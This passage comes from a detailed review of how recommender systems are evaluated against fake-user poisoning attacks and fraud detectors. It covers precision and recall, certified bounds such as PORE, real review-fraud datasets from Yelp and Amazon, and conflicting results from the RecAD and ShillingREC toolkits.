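Some of that change may not come from the misclicks. Neural models start from random values, so training one twice on identical data can produce different lists. A tester could first measure this variation by training the model twice on the base data and comparing the two sets of lists.

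A recommender that showed everyone the same ten bestsellers could have perfect list similarity and still be of little use. List similarity is also measured against the original list, even though the base data may already contain fraud. If a defence removes some of that fraud only after the tester adds more, the similarity score will fall even though the lists may have improved.

### Detection scores

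Testers can compare a detector's decisions with the list of fake accounts they added. Here precision and recall count users instead of recommended items:

precision = fake users flagged / all users flagged

recall = fake users flagged / all fake users

accuracy = correct decisions / all users

Precision shows how far an operator can trust a flag, and recall shows how much of the attack the detector found. Accuracy counts both false flags and missed fakes, but it is a poor guide when nearly everyone is genuine. If 100 of 10,000 users are fake, a detector that flags no one is still 99% accurate.

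| Detector | Fake users flagged | Genuine users flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | Undefined | 0% |
| Flags 290 users | 90 | 200 | 97.9% | 31% | 90% |

The detector that flags no one has higher accuracy. The other catches most of the attack, but more than two-thirds of the users it flags are genuine. Wang, Lian and colleagues argue that detectors built for high recall inevitably delete normal data, which can bias the recommendations.

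Precision also depends on the attack budget, even when recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. In the bandwagon attack on MIND, SemanticShield caught every fake user and wrongly flagged 110 of the 50,000 genuine users (0.22%). Its precision would be 82% with the stated 500 fake users, but 35% if there were 60, as the reported detection rates suggest.

None of these scores measures the damage done by the fake users a detector misses. A detector with 90% recall misses 10 of 100 fake users, and IndirectAD used only 10 to promote an obscure book on a sparse dataset. A complete test of a detector therefore also measures how much the attack still affects its target item when a recommender is trained on the remaining data.

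### Certified bounds

The scores so far measure robustness only against attacks that someone has tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no corruption of a specified kind and size can push a result past a stated limit.

One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote on the model's answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the usual formula for a classifier:

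r = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The answer can't change if the input moves by less than r. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.64. That could be useful for an image, whose pixels can change slightly. But in a table of ones and blanks, adding one click moves the input by 1, so this certificate wouldn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues also consider smoothing difficult for recommenders because their inputs are discrete.

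The certificate for factorization machines mentioned earlier bounds how far a prediction can move when an attacker changes some of the features in a trained model's input. It doesn't cover fake users in the training data. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the most popular approach to certifying robustness against poisoning is to train many models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

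*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to recommenders. It draws a random sample of s of the dataset's n users, trains a recommender on that sample and uses it to recommend items to the sampled users. It repeats this many times, counting each recommendation as a vote, then gives each user the N items that received the most votes for that user. A few fake users can't influence the samples that don't contain them, so they can change only some of the votes.

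For each user, PORE calculates a number r such that at least r of the N recommended items are guaranteed to belong to a chosen set, whatever ratings up to e fake users give. If the chosen set is the user's original list, r is the number of recommendations guaranteed to remain. If it is the user's held-out test items, r/N is the certified precision, a lower bound on precision under any such attack. PORE estimates the votes from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee is statistical. With the default settings, the chance that r is wrong for even one user is at most 0.001.

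The proof works with any underlying recommender and allows for a very strong attacker, who knows all the data and can have each fake user rate every item. The price is a guarantee that shrinks quickly. When each sampled recommender suggests one item, as in PORE's default settings, the theorem implies that

r < (N + 1) × q

where q is the probability that a sample containing the user has no fake users in it. The table applies this to MovieLens-100K, with 943 users, samples of 200 and lists of 10.

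| Fake users | Samples without fake users (q) | Highest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 of 10 items |
| 5 | 31% | 3 of 10 items |
| 9 (a 1% budget) | 12% | 1 of 10 items |
| 11 | 7% | None |

These figures are upper limits. The actual guarantee will usually be lower, because they assume that the sampled recommenders give no votes to items outside the chosen set. On MovieLens-1M, with samples of 500 users, the guarantee falls to zero at 28 fake users, fewer than half the number that a 1% budget allows. When the guarantee is zero, this proof can't rule out a successful attack, but such an attack may not exist.

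Smaller samples are less likely to contain fake users. With samples of 50 on MovieLens-100K, the ceiling for nine fake users rises from one item to six, but each recommender learns from only 50 people. Jia and colleagues also suggest improving the guarantee by limiting how many items a fake user can rate, since someone who rates all 1,682 films would be easy to spot.

When there was no attack, PORE's voting had little effect on accuracy in the team's tests. On MovieLens-100K, with samples of 300, an item-based recommender's precision was 33.1% alone and 33.3% with PORE. On MovieLens-1M, with samples of 1,000, precision fell from 27.0% to 26.3%. PORE needs much more computation because it trains 100,000 recommenders by default. The team reduced this to 1,000 for MovieLens-10M.

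PORE's certificate doesn't cover attacks that promote a particular item. Even if eight of every user's ten recommendations are guaranteed to survive, an attacker could put the same target item in one of the other two places on every list. The target HR@10 could then rise from 0% to 100% without breaking the guarantee. Jia and colleagues don't derive a limit on how many genuine users could see the target, and leave that for future work.

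The certificate also assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same, so it doesn't cover misclicks added to their histories. And the calculation has to start from clean ratings. If MovieLens already contains fake users, PORE treats them as genuine and certifies the recommendations they helped to produce.

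## Real fraud and the shortage of labelled data

Most of these scores depend on knowing which users are fake, and testers know because they created the fake users themselves. To find out whether real manipulation does similar damage, researchers need data with labelled cases of real fraud and enough of each user's history to train a recommender, but few datasets have both.

### Taking real spammers out

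Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, removed suspected fraud instead of adding simulated attacks. They trained a recommender on each of four Amazon and Yelp datasets, then took out all the suspected spammers and trained it again.

In the two Yelp datasets, a user counted as a spammer if Yelp's software had filtered out at least one of the user's reviews. Amazon's data have no such label, so a user there counted as a spammer after giving a product four or five stars in a review whose helpfulness ratio, based on shoppers' votes, was 0.4 or less.

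The recommender was a form of matrix factorization with 40 numbers in each embedding. The team used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the ratings into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They measured the root mean square error in predicted stars for genuine users only, along with the prediction shift.

| Dataset | Users | Ratings | Spammers | Error with spammers | Error without | Prediction shift | Genuine users harmed by spam |
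|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 252,056 | 3.26% | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.122 | 0.7% |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 428,781 | 4.12% | 1.056 | 1.053 | 0.047 | 5.6% |
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 5,857 | 14.92% | 1.124 | 1.125 | 0.150 | 4% |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 66,060 | 20.25% | 1.039 | 1.034 | 0.133 | 26.6% |

Removing the spammers hardly changed the average error, and on two datasets the error rose. The prediction shifts, between 0.047 and 0.15, were far below the 0.5 to 1.5 that earlier researchers had reported for simulated attacks. Shrestha and colleagues argue that these shifts are too small to promote or demote a product.

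The effect of spam varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. On Yelp restaurants, more than a quarter of genuine users got worse recommendations because of the spam. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the amount of spam in that dataset. But Yelp hotels had more than three times the share of spammers that Amazon health had, and a smaller share of its users got worse recommendations, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. The users who benefited from removing spam either nearly always agreed with the majority or often disagreed with it. The team suggests that crude spammers harm the first group, while spammers who imitate typical customers harm the second.

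This was a two-page preliminary study of one type of recommender, and its labels were only proxies for fraud. The datasets were also poorly suited to testing recommendations, because users averaged only 1.2 to 1.9 ratings. When a user's only rating falls into the test set, the recommender has no data from that user to learn from. Removing spammers also shrinks the training data, in one case by a fifth of the users. Removing the same number of random genuine users for comparison would have separated the effect of fraud from the effect of less data.

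### The follow-up

The same team, Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, later tested five recommenders in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks* (2021), using the same four data sources and labelling rules. Prediction shifts were again small, from 0.087 to 0.160. On the Yelp data, removing spammers did not significantly change how often the items they had reviewed appeared in users' top five.

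The follow-up supports the original finding, but it isn't an independent replication, and some of its figures disagree with the earlier ones. With the same form of matrix factorization and the same main settings, the prediction shift on Amazon health was 0.047 in the original and 0.101 in the follow-up. Removing spammers from Amazon beauty raised the error in 2018 but lowered it slightly in the follow-up, from 0.912 to 0.905. The share of spammers in that dataset also changed, from 3.26% to 3.57%. Differences in error this small probably depend on details of the set-up.

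The reported share of users harmed changed even more, rising from 0.7% in 2018 to 29% in the 2021 paper for Amazon beauty, and from 5.6% to 25% for Amazon health. The later figures seem to count every user in the group whose ratings differed most from the consensus. In Amazon beauty, this group had 48,929 users, or 29% of the total. Removing spammers usually improved predictions for this group, but that doesn't mean every member had been getting worse recommendations.

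Comparing real and simulated prediction shifts also requires care. The 2021 paper averages absolute changes, so rises and falls don't cancel out. Retraining on slightly different data would produce some change even without fraud, so the true effect of fraud could be smaller than reported. However, the average covers every item with at least one suspicious review, whereas a simulated attacker typically concentrates all the fake users on a few targets. An item targeted by a real, concentrated campaign could have shifted much more than the average. The results show that suspected fraud had little effect on the typical affected item, but they don't show how far a determined attacker could shift predictions.

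### What Yelp's filter labels

Yelp's software sorts reviews into "Recommended" and "Not Recommended". Those in the second group remain accessible but don't affect a business's rating. Researchers have collected reviews from both groups into three larger datasets. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) tests fraud detectors on all three, and *ColluEagle* (2019) does so on two of them, YelpNYC and YelpZip.

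| Dataset | Reviews | Users | Businesses | Filtered reviews | Users with a filtered review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 67,395 | 38,063 | 201 | 13.23% | 20.33% |
| YelpNYC | 359,052 | 160,225 | 923 | 10.27% | 17.79% |
| YelpZip | 608,598 | 260,277 | 5,044 | 13.22% | 23.91% |

These datasets contain users, businesses and ratings, so a tester can train a recommender on them. But even YelpZip averages only 2.3 reviews per user, and requiring at least 10 reviews per user would remove more than three-quarters of its users. The average spammer in YelpZip has only 1.3 filtered reviews, so this requirement would also remove most of the labelled spammers unless they had written many other reviews.

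A review that Yelp filters out isn't necessarily fake. Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022), in *Reviews in motion*, list Yelp's four reasons for not recommending a review: conflicts of interest, solicited reviews, reliability and usefulness. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) adds that Yelp generally hides short and low-quality reviews. The usual labelling rule makes this worse, because if one review is filtered as unhelpful, the rule labels its author a spammer and all their other reviews spam.

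Yelp's filter also misses fraud. *Detecting Singleton Review Spammers Using Semantic Similarity* (2016) cites an earlier finding that the spammers Yelp caught seemed to have "overdone faking" in trying to sound genuine. More careful spammers would appear in the data as honest users.

Yelp's decisions also change over time. In 2020, Amos and colleagues collected reviews for about 200 Chicago businesses whose reviews other researchers had collected in 2012. They then compared the status of every review that appeared in both collections.

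| | Recommended in 2012 | Not recommended in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2020 | 56,048 | 3,566 |
| Not recommended in 2020 | 2,249 | 5,059 |

By 2020, Yelp was recommending 41.3% of the reviews it had filtered out in 2012. If the 2020 decisions were correct, a detector that perfectly reproduced the 2012 decisions would have 59% precision and 69% recall. The later decisions may be better, because Yelp had eight more years of evidence, but they are not final either. In a separate set of Chicago data, more than 1,200 reviews changed status at least twice within 11 months.

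Some label changes seem to reflect how active an account is. Yelp began recommending one author's first review after the author posted three more. When an author with several reviews had one reclassified, all of that author's reviews ended up with the same status in 924 of 1,175 cases. A detector trained on these labels may therefore learn to rate newcomers as suspicious, including genuine ones.

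### Why copying the filter scores well

When the labels come from one platform's filter, a detector scores higher for agreeing with that filter, even where the filter is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the platform filters out 100 reviews, of which 60 are fake and 40 are genuine. Detector A flags the same 100 reviews as the filter. Detector B flags the 60 fakes that the filter caught, another 30 that it missed, and 10 genuine reviews that it did not remove.

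| | Precision and recall against the filter | Precision and recall against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 60% |
| Detector B | 60% | 90% |

Detector B is much better than A, but a test that treats the filter's decisions as the truth ranks it far lower. The test counts the 30 extra fakes B finds as false alarms and lowers B's recall for not flagging 40 genuine reviews that the filter flagged. A defence that works well on another platform could also score badly, because the labels partly reflect what Yelp considers a useful review. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) raises the related objection that research relying on filtered reviews can't show how to find the fakes that currently get past the filter.

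### Votes, invented reviews and observed purchases

Labels based on helpfulness votes don't depend on a platform's software, but they do depend on the opinions of other shoppers. An honest customer who loves an unpopular product can easily attract unhelpful votes. The rule that Shrestha and colleagues used applies only to ratings of four or five, so it can't identify a fake one-star review, and removing the users it labels removes many high ratings. This may be why predictions got worse for many mainstream users in the 2021 Amazon tests. The team suggests that the recommender lost information from people with similar ratings. The Amazon data can be used to train a recommender, but they have the same shortage of ratings per user.

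Other researchers have created or inferred examples of fraud. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* describes one dataset that treats duplicate and near-duplicate Amazon reviews as fake, which misses any fake with original wording. Another contains hotel reviews that researchers paid online workers to invent. Those labels are certain, but the workers had no real reviewing history for a recommender to learn from.

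The most direct evidence comes from watching sellers buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where Amazon sellers look for reviewers. A later network study by He and colleagues used the same approach and found about 23 such Facebook groups on an average day in 2020. Each group had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day, or about 13,000 a day across all the groups. The seller usually refunds the product's price after the reviewer posts a five-star review. Research assistants recorded a random sample of about 1,500 products, and the team added 2,714 competing products for comparison.

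These labels apply to products, so a tester would know which items sellers had tried to promote but not which reviewers had taken money. The team also selected the data by product, so a reviewer's other purchases on Amazon are largely missing. The collection is therefore more useful for finding suspicious products than for training and testing a recommender.

Paid reviewing differs from the usual simulation. Simulated fake users typically all promote the same target, whereas a hired reviewer may have years of genuine purchases and then promote products for many unrelated sellers. A study by He and colleagues found that products buying reviews were closely connected because they drew on the same limited pool of reviewers. The sellers in the sample bought only positive reviews, presumably to raise their star ratings, which helps with every shopper who sees the page. A simulated attacker instead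 chooses filler items to influence collaborative filtering. This difference in aim may partly explain why real fraud shifts recommendations less than simulated attacks do.

The network alone was enough to identify many of the products. A classifier that used only four measures of how products were connected reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for one that used the review text. Combining all available features raised accuracy to 86.0%. Sellers would find it hard to avoid network-based detection without recruiting different reviewers, whereas reviewers can easily change their wording.

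### Why platforms keep their records

Platforms have better evidence of fraud than outsiders do, such as payment records and the accounts they have banned. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, note that regulators and other outsiders usually can't get this data. Yelp shows some of the reviews it removed for violating its terms of service, which Amos and colleagues collected in their later rounds but didn't analyse. Even a full record of enforcement would include only the fraud that a platform had found and acted on, so it would have the same bias as the filter. To train a recommender, researchers would also need the rest of each banned account's history.

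Platforms have said little to explain their secrecy, so the likely reasons are partly inference. According to Amos and colleagues, Yelp acknowledges that its software sometimes reclassifies reviews but doesn't disclose how often.

Privacy is one reason for platforms not to publish labelled fraud data. Amos and colleagues had only public reviews, but they still replaced the text and the reviewers' details with identifiers in the version they share, and they ask researchers to justify any request for more. A platform that published labels would also be accusing its own customers of fraud, sometimes falsely. It would reveal how much fraud it had failed to stop, while regulators in the United States and Britain are investigating fake reviews. Labelled examples would also help attackers because, as He and colleagues point out, paid reviewers can stop using any phrase that they know a filter looks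 for.

### Searching data without labels

Some researchers run a detector on real data and examine what it flags. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a bottom line for poisoning?*, introduced STOP, which detects attacks that use few accounts and imitate genuine users. In simulated attacks, STOP improved the detection rate by an average of 12.34% over existing methods and reduced false alarms by 2.75%. The team then applied it to unlabelled real data and reported "fingerprints" of attackers, including extreme ratings and contradictory review styles. They also analysed the items that the suspected attackers had targeted.

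Feng and colleagues treat these findings as support for STOP's reliability in practice. The findings are weaker evidence than the simulated results, because without labels nobody can calculate how many attackers the detector missed or how many honest users it flagged. Genuine customers also give extreme ratings, and a detector that looks for unusual rating patterns will tend to flag users who have them, whether or not they are frauds. A stronger check would test whether the flagged accounts had reviewed products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers.

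He et al. faced a similar problem when they moved from their labelled sample to 11 million Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They sorted about 65,000 products into 20 clusters, then used their trained classifier to estimate which products had reviews bought by their sellers. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those the classifier flagged. But the clustering and the classifier both used the network features, so some agreement between them was inevitable.

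The number of suspected products is also hard to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports about 1,500, or 2.3% of the large sample. In the small labelled sample, the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the comparison products. The same error rate in the large sample would produce more than 7,000 false flags, well above the total number flagged. The rate clearly doesn't apply there, and the team had no labels to calculate a new one.

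Overgoor and colleagues checked their method against recruitment they had observed independently. It recovered 92.2% of the known recruited reviewers, and 87 of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews belonged to products seen in Facebook recruitment groups. This comes closer to what recommender researchers need because it identifies accounts as well as products. However, the two figures don't measure how many ordinary customers the method would flag across all of Amazon.

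### Fraud in the "clean" data

Overgoor and colleagues applied their method to a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023 and found that about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase appeared to belong to a coordinated campaign. Even if the true share is much lower, a tester who adds 1% fake users to such data may be adding less fraud than it already contains.

Preparing the data doesn't solve this. Dropping inactive users would remove throwaway accounts, but it would also remove many honest occasional customers and keep hired reviewers with long histories. Amos and colleagues note that Yelp's official academic dataset leaves out the reviews that Yelp doesn't recommend. Any fraud left in the dataset has already passed Yelp's filter, so a defence that detects the same kinds of fraud as Yelp's software would find little.

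Undiscovered fraud in a dataset distorts detection scores. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 users, 300 of whom are undiscovered fraudsters, and a tester adds 100 simulated ones. A detector flags 90 of the simulated fraudsters, 270 of the real ones and no honest users. Every flag is correct, but the tester counts the 270 real fraudsters as false alarms and reports a precision of 25%. A detector that flags only the 90 simulated fraudsters gets 100%. If the tester also trains detectors on this data, with the original users as examples of honest behaviour, the detectors learn to classify real fraud as honest.

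Target scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose bought reviews have already raised an item's hit rate from 1% to 3%, and a simulated attack raises it to 5%. A defence that removed both kinds of fraud would bring the rate back to 1%. An evaluator who took 3% as the clean baseline would think the defence had hidden a legitimate item from two-thirds of its audience.

Overall accuracy may suffer less. Shrestha and colleagues usually found only small changes in average error when they removed suspected spammers. However, their labels would have excluded any fraud that Yelp's filter or Amazon's voters missed.

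## What shared toolkits standardise and what they found

Real fraud rarely comes with reliable labels, so most researchers simulate it, many with their own code. Several teams have published toolkits that let others run the same attacks, detectors and recommenders. A toolkit removes some accidental differences between tests, but its users still choose most of the settings. When two toolkits were used to test the same attacks on MovieLens-1M, the results conflicted on whether some of the attacks work at all.

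The oldest of five such toolkits is *SDLib*, which dates from 2017. Written by the GitHub users Coder-Yu, somnussyq and colleagues, it collects five methods for detecting fake users and includes a program that generates fake profiles. *RGRecSys* adds robustness tests to RecBole, a general recommender library. *RecAD*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues, connects attacks, detectors and recommenders in one pipeline. *ARLib*, by Ma, Wang and Li, concentrates on attacks; Wang, Gao and colleagues introduced it in their survey of attacks. Cheng and colleagues included a library, *ShillingREC*, in their 2024 review.

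| | SDLib | RGRecSys | RecAD | ARLib | ShillingREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | User's own file | RecBole's 28 | 7 in the paper, 11 in the README | Several common ones | 3 tested |
| Attacks | Adjustable fake profiles | Random changes to ratings | 8 tested | More than 15 | 6 tested |
| Defences | 5 detectors | None | 6 detectors | No defence module | No defence module |
| Natural noise | None | Missing interactions, wrong user details | None | None | None |
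| Victim models | None | RecBole's 73 | Matrix factorization, LightGCN, NCF | At least 7, including LightGCN and SGL | Matrix factorization, NeuMF, LightGCN, SGL |
| Scores | Detection | Change in NDCG and AUC | Target HR, detection | Attack strength, robustness | Target HR and NDCG, rating error |
| Release | 2017, last known change 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |

The date of SDLib's last change comes from ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Coder-Yu and colleagues wrote the toolkit for Python 2.7, which Wang, Ye and colleagues call obsolete. The count of ARLib's victim models comes from a copy of its README (the instructions that accompany the code) hosted by openaitx.

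Only RGRecSys simulates anything like natural noise, and it includes no defences to test. Its simulated attack, in which a malicious web page makes users change their ratings without knowing it, also resembles noise. In the example on MovieLens-100K, the RGRecSys team replaced a random 10% of the training ratings, about 8,000, with random values and targeted no particular item. If the values were drawn evenly from 1 to 5, about 1,600 ratings would have stayed the same. All five recommenders in this test got worse at ranking, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a liked item above a disliked one. The team warns that one dataset and a few trials are too little for strong conclusions.

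### RecAD from data to score

A RecAD test starts with a built-in dataset or a table with the required column names. The README example by Wang, Ye and colleagues uses their filtered version of MovieLens-1M, with 468,649 interactions for training, 49,390 for validation and 49,494 for testing. The split leaves 273 users with no interactions in the test set.

RecAD then controls which data the attacker can see. In the README example, the attacker gets the ratings of 20% of users, while the victim model is trained on interactions without ratings. The attack model is trained on its share of the data and produces fake profiles, which RecAD adds to the full training set.

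If the test has no defence, the victim model trains on this mixture. Otherwise, a detector first trains on the mixture and removes the users it flags as fake, and the victim model trains on the rest. The attack and the detector both change the number of users, so RecAD builds the victim model, which needs an embedding for each user, only after both have finished. Finally, it calculates the hit rate, which is how often the target items appear in people's top k recommendations. A tester can use the same code to compare the hit rate without an attack, with an attack, and with both an attack and a detector.

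RecAD's pipeline also has no ready-made way to compare the two main kinds of defence, filtering the data and changing how the recommender trains. It is designed for defences that return a filtered dataset, and all six that it includes are detectors. PamaCF changes the training and does not remove users, so a tester would have to add it as a new victim model.

### RecAD's attack results

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the four classic attacks and four that learn their fake profiles. Three of these, AUSH, WGAN and Leg-UP, use or build on generative adversarial networks. The fourth, AIA, is an optimised attack that Cheng and colleagues list with RevAdv, the attack described earlier. The table shows the target hit rates.

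| Attack | MovieLens-1M HR@10 | MovieLens-1M HR@50 | Yelp HR@10 | Yelp HR@50 | Amazon games HR@10 | Amazon games HR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 2.97% | 1.14% | 3.75% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Random | 0.50% | 2.28% | 0.78% | 2.14% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.16% | 1.67% | 0.53% | 1.69% | 0.85% | 4.63% |
| Bandwagon | 0.59% | 2.67% | 0.66% | 2.57% | 0.50% | 5.23% |
| Segment | 0.69% | 2.88% | 0.57% | 1.53% | 3.97% | 6.75% |
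| WGAN | 0.23% | 1.49% | 1.43% | 2.54% | 16.46% | 20.43% |
| AIA | 0.78% | 4.59% | 1.87% | 4.65% | 4.41% | 42.78% |
| AUSH | 0.71% | 4.34% | 1.35% | 3.93% | 5.83% | 43.92% |
| Leg-UP | 0.94% | 2.83% | 0.68% | 1.62% | 18.47% | 22.86% |

On Yelp, all four simple attacks made the target items less visible, lowering their HR@10 from 1.14% without an attack to between 0.53% and 0.78%. They also lowered the hit ratio in lists of 20, 50 and 100.

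Fake users might have this effect if they pull the target item's embedding towards their own odd mixture of items and away from the real users who would otherwise have seen it. The effect could also be due to chance. The team reports no error bars, and all four attacks are compared with the same baseline, so one unusually high result without an attack would make all four look counterproductive.

The effect of AIA depended heavily on the dataset. It raised HR@50 from 2.97% to 4.59% on MovieLens-1M, but from 0.03% to 42.78% on Amazon games. The Amazon version has 3,179 users, so that increase is from about one user to 1,360.

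Amazon games is about 12 times sparser than this version of MovieLens-1M, which should help an attacker. But Yelp is even sparser, and AIA added only 0.9 percentage points there, perhaps because Yelp is also much larger. Wang, Ye and colleagues don't give the number of fake users, the victim model or the method for choosing targets for this experiment, so readers can't tell how much sparsity and size each affected the results.

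The team states that AIA and AUSH performed best "across all metrics and datasets", but in its own table Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 on MovieLens-1M and Amazon games, and the highest HR@20 on Amazon games. AIA or AUSH led in the other nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and list length. On Yelp, Leg-UP did worse than no attack at every list length, and even AUSH did slightly worse than no attack for lists of 100 (6.17% against 6.30%).

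List length can therefore change which attack scores higher. On Amazon games, Leg-UP's HR@10 was four times AIA's, but AIA's HR@50 was nearly twice Leg-UP's. AIA placed the targets between 21st and 50th for about a third of users, which a top-20 score would not count. Some of the other gaps are small, such as Leg-UP's lead over AIA in HR@10 on MovieLens-1M, which amounts to about 10 users for each target item.

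The paper also describes the random attack as the weakest everywhere. On MovieLens-1M and Yelp, the average attack was weaker at every list length.

### Where the detectors' labels came from

A supervised detector learns from users already labelled as real or fake. SDLib's generator writes these labels when it creates the fake profiles. SDLib can then split the labelled users into training and test sets, in which case the detector trains on some fake users from an attack and is tested on others from the same attack.

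RecAD includes all five of SDLib's detection methods and adds BayesDetector. Wang, Ye and colleagues say that supervised detectors need labelled data and that RecAD trains defences on the attacked dataset, but they don't say how they labelled the training data. The labels probably came from the simulated attacks. If so, the supervised detectors had been trained on examples of the attack they were meant to detect. GraphRfi didn't have this advantage when it failed against the bandwagon attack on MIND.

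The detectors behaved differently, as the results for AIA show. The false alarm rates and the share of fake users in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Labels needed | Fake users caught | Genuine users flagged | Precision | Fake users in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | All | 63.0% | 15.5% | 72.0% | 39% |
| CoDetector | All | 84.6% | 13.9% | 79.6% | 39% |
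| BayesDetector | All | 91.0% | 5.4% | 91.5% | 39% |
| SemiSAD | Some | 0% | 0% | Nobody flagged | 10.5% |
| PCASelectUser | None | 3.4% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 5% |
| FAP | None | 18.4% | 0.8% | 52.6% | 5% |

SemiSAD labelled every user as genuine under all five attacks in the comparison. It therefore misclassified only the fake users, although Wang, Ye and colleagues say that it misclassified both kinds. The team calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for genuine and fake users. Under AIA, SemiSAD and BayesDetector both had an F1 of 0.945 for genuine users, even though SemiSAD caught no fake users and BayesDetector caught 91% of them.

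The last column shows a problem with comparing the detectors. If a detector catches a share r of the fake users, wrongly flags a share f of the genuine ones and has precision p, then

fake users per genuine user = f × p / ( r × (1 − p) )

This gives 0.64 fake users per genuine user for BayesDetector and 0.05 for PCASelectUser. The supervised detectors therefore seem to have been tested on data with a much higher proportion of fake users, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

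If there were five fake users per 100 genuine ones and every detector kept the same detection and false alarm rates, BayesDetector's precision would fall from 91.5% to 46%, CoDetector's from 79.6% to 23% and DegreeSAD's from 72% to 17%. FAP would have the highest precision, at about 53%, but would miss more than four-fifths of the fake users. Against WGAN and Leg-UP, FAP caught about a third of the fake users and flagged no genuine ones.

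Wang, Ye and colleagues praise the supervised detectors for their consistency. DegreeSAD's F1 for fake users stayed between 0.669 and 0.672 against five very different attacks. This is surprising, because a random attack and an optimised one should leave different traces. The team may have scored these detectors on a separate labelled collection, which would explain both the consistency and the higher share of fake users, but this is unclear from the paper.

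### When detection appears to help the attacker

Wang, Ye and colleagues also retrained the recommender after using PCASelectUser to filter MovieLens-1M. With the average attack and WGAN, the target items became more visible after filtering. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the fake users were indistinguishable from real ones or that the detector wasn't designed for these attacks. Either could explain a filter having no effect, but not why the target items became more visible.

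The attack results suggest a simpler explanation. Both attacks had pushed the targets below their normal hit rate on MovieLens-1M, so removing fake users would raise it. Under the average attack, a perfect detector would have raised HR@10 from 0.16% to 0.50%. A tester who compared only the rates under attack and after defence would count that recovery as a failure.

Even this explanation may overstate the effect of PCASelectUser, which was far from accurate. If its published detection scores apply to MovieLens-1M, it removed about 17 of some 300 fake users under WGAN, along with about 83 genuine ones. The numbers were the same under Leg-UP, yet that attack went from the highest HR@10 of any attack to the lowest. Removing one fake user in 18 seems unlikely to cause such a fall. The loss of genuine users or ordinary variation between training runs may have mattered more, and repeating the runs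 would help to determine which.

Wang, Ye and colleagues recommend reporting both detection scores and the target's hit rate after retraining. Their results support this advice, provided testers also report the hit rate without an attack.

### The same attacks in a second toolkit

Cheng and colleagues ran four of the same attacks in ShillingREC. They chose target items at random and added fake users equal to 20% of the users in the training data, far more than the 1% common elsewhere. The table compares target HR@50 on MovieLens-1M in the two toolkits. SGL is a graph-based model with an additional training signal that needs no labels.

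| Toolkit and victim model | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | AIA or RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecAD, model not stated | 2.97% | 2.28% | 2.67% | 4.34% | 4.59% |
| ShillingREC, matrix factorization | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.20% | 44.56% | 0.62% |
| ShillingREC, NeuMF | 1.56% | 3.65% | 2.64% | 5.77% | 2.72% |
| ShillingREC, LightGCN | 1.58% | 1.45% | 1.08% | 1.29% | 2.42% |
| ShillingREC, SGL | 1.73% | 1.09% | 1.28% | 1.80% | 2.86% |

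The random and bandwagon attacks lowered the target's hit rate in RecAD and for three of the four models in ShillingREC. This makes RecAD's surprising results less likely to be a fluke, especially since Cheng and colleagues used so many fake users. However, both attacks worked on NeuMF, so a tester who used only that model would conclude that simple attacks are effective.

The results for AUSH differ even more. It raised the hit rate by nearly half in RecAD. In ShillingREC, it lowered the hit rate for LightGCN and multiplied it by almost 60 for matrix factorization. The toolkits use the same names for the attack and the dataset but different numbers of fake users, and they may also use different targets, training settings and versions of the data.

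Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is more robust than the other models, but on MovieLens-1M the ranking depends on the attack. SGL resisted AUSH well. RevAdv, however, raised SGL's hit rate by 1.13 percentage points and LightGCN's by 0.84, while slightly reducing the rate for matrix factorization.

Some of the largest effects ShillingREC reports are on CiaoDVD, a dataset of film reviews. A bandwagon attack on NeuMF raised the target's HR@10 from 0% to 96.3%. The full dataset has 17,615 users, but every hit rate in the results is a multiple of 1/462, so the test probably covered only 462 people and one target item. A random attack on the same model moved the target into nearly everyone's top 50 (HR@50 rose from 2.2% to 98.9%) but into no one's top 10 (HR@10 stayed at 0%).

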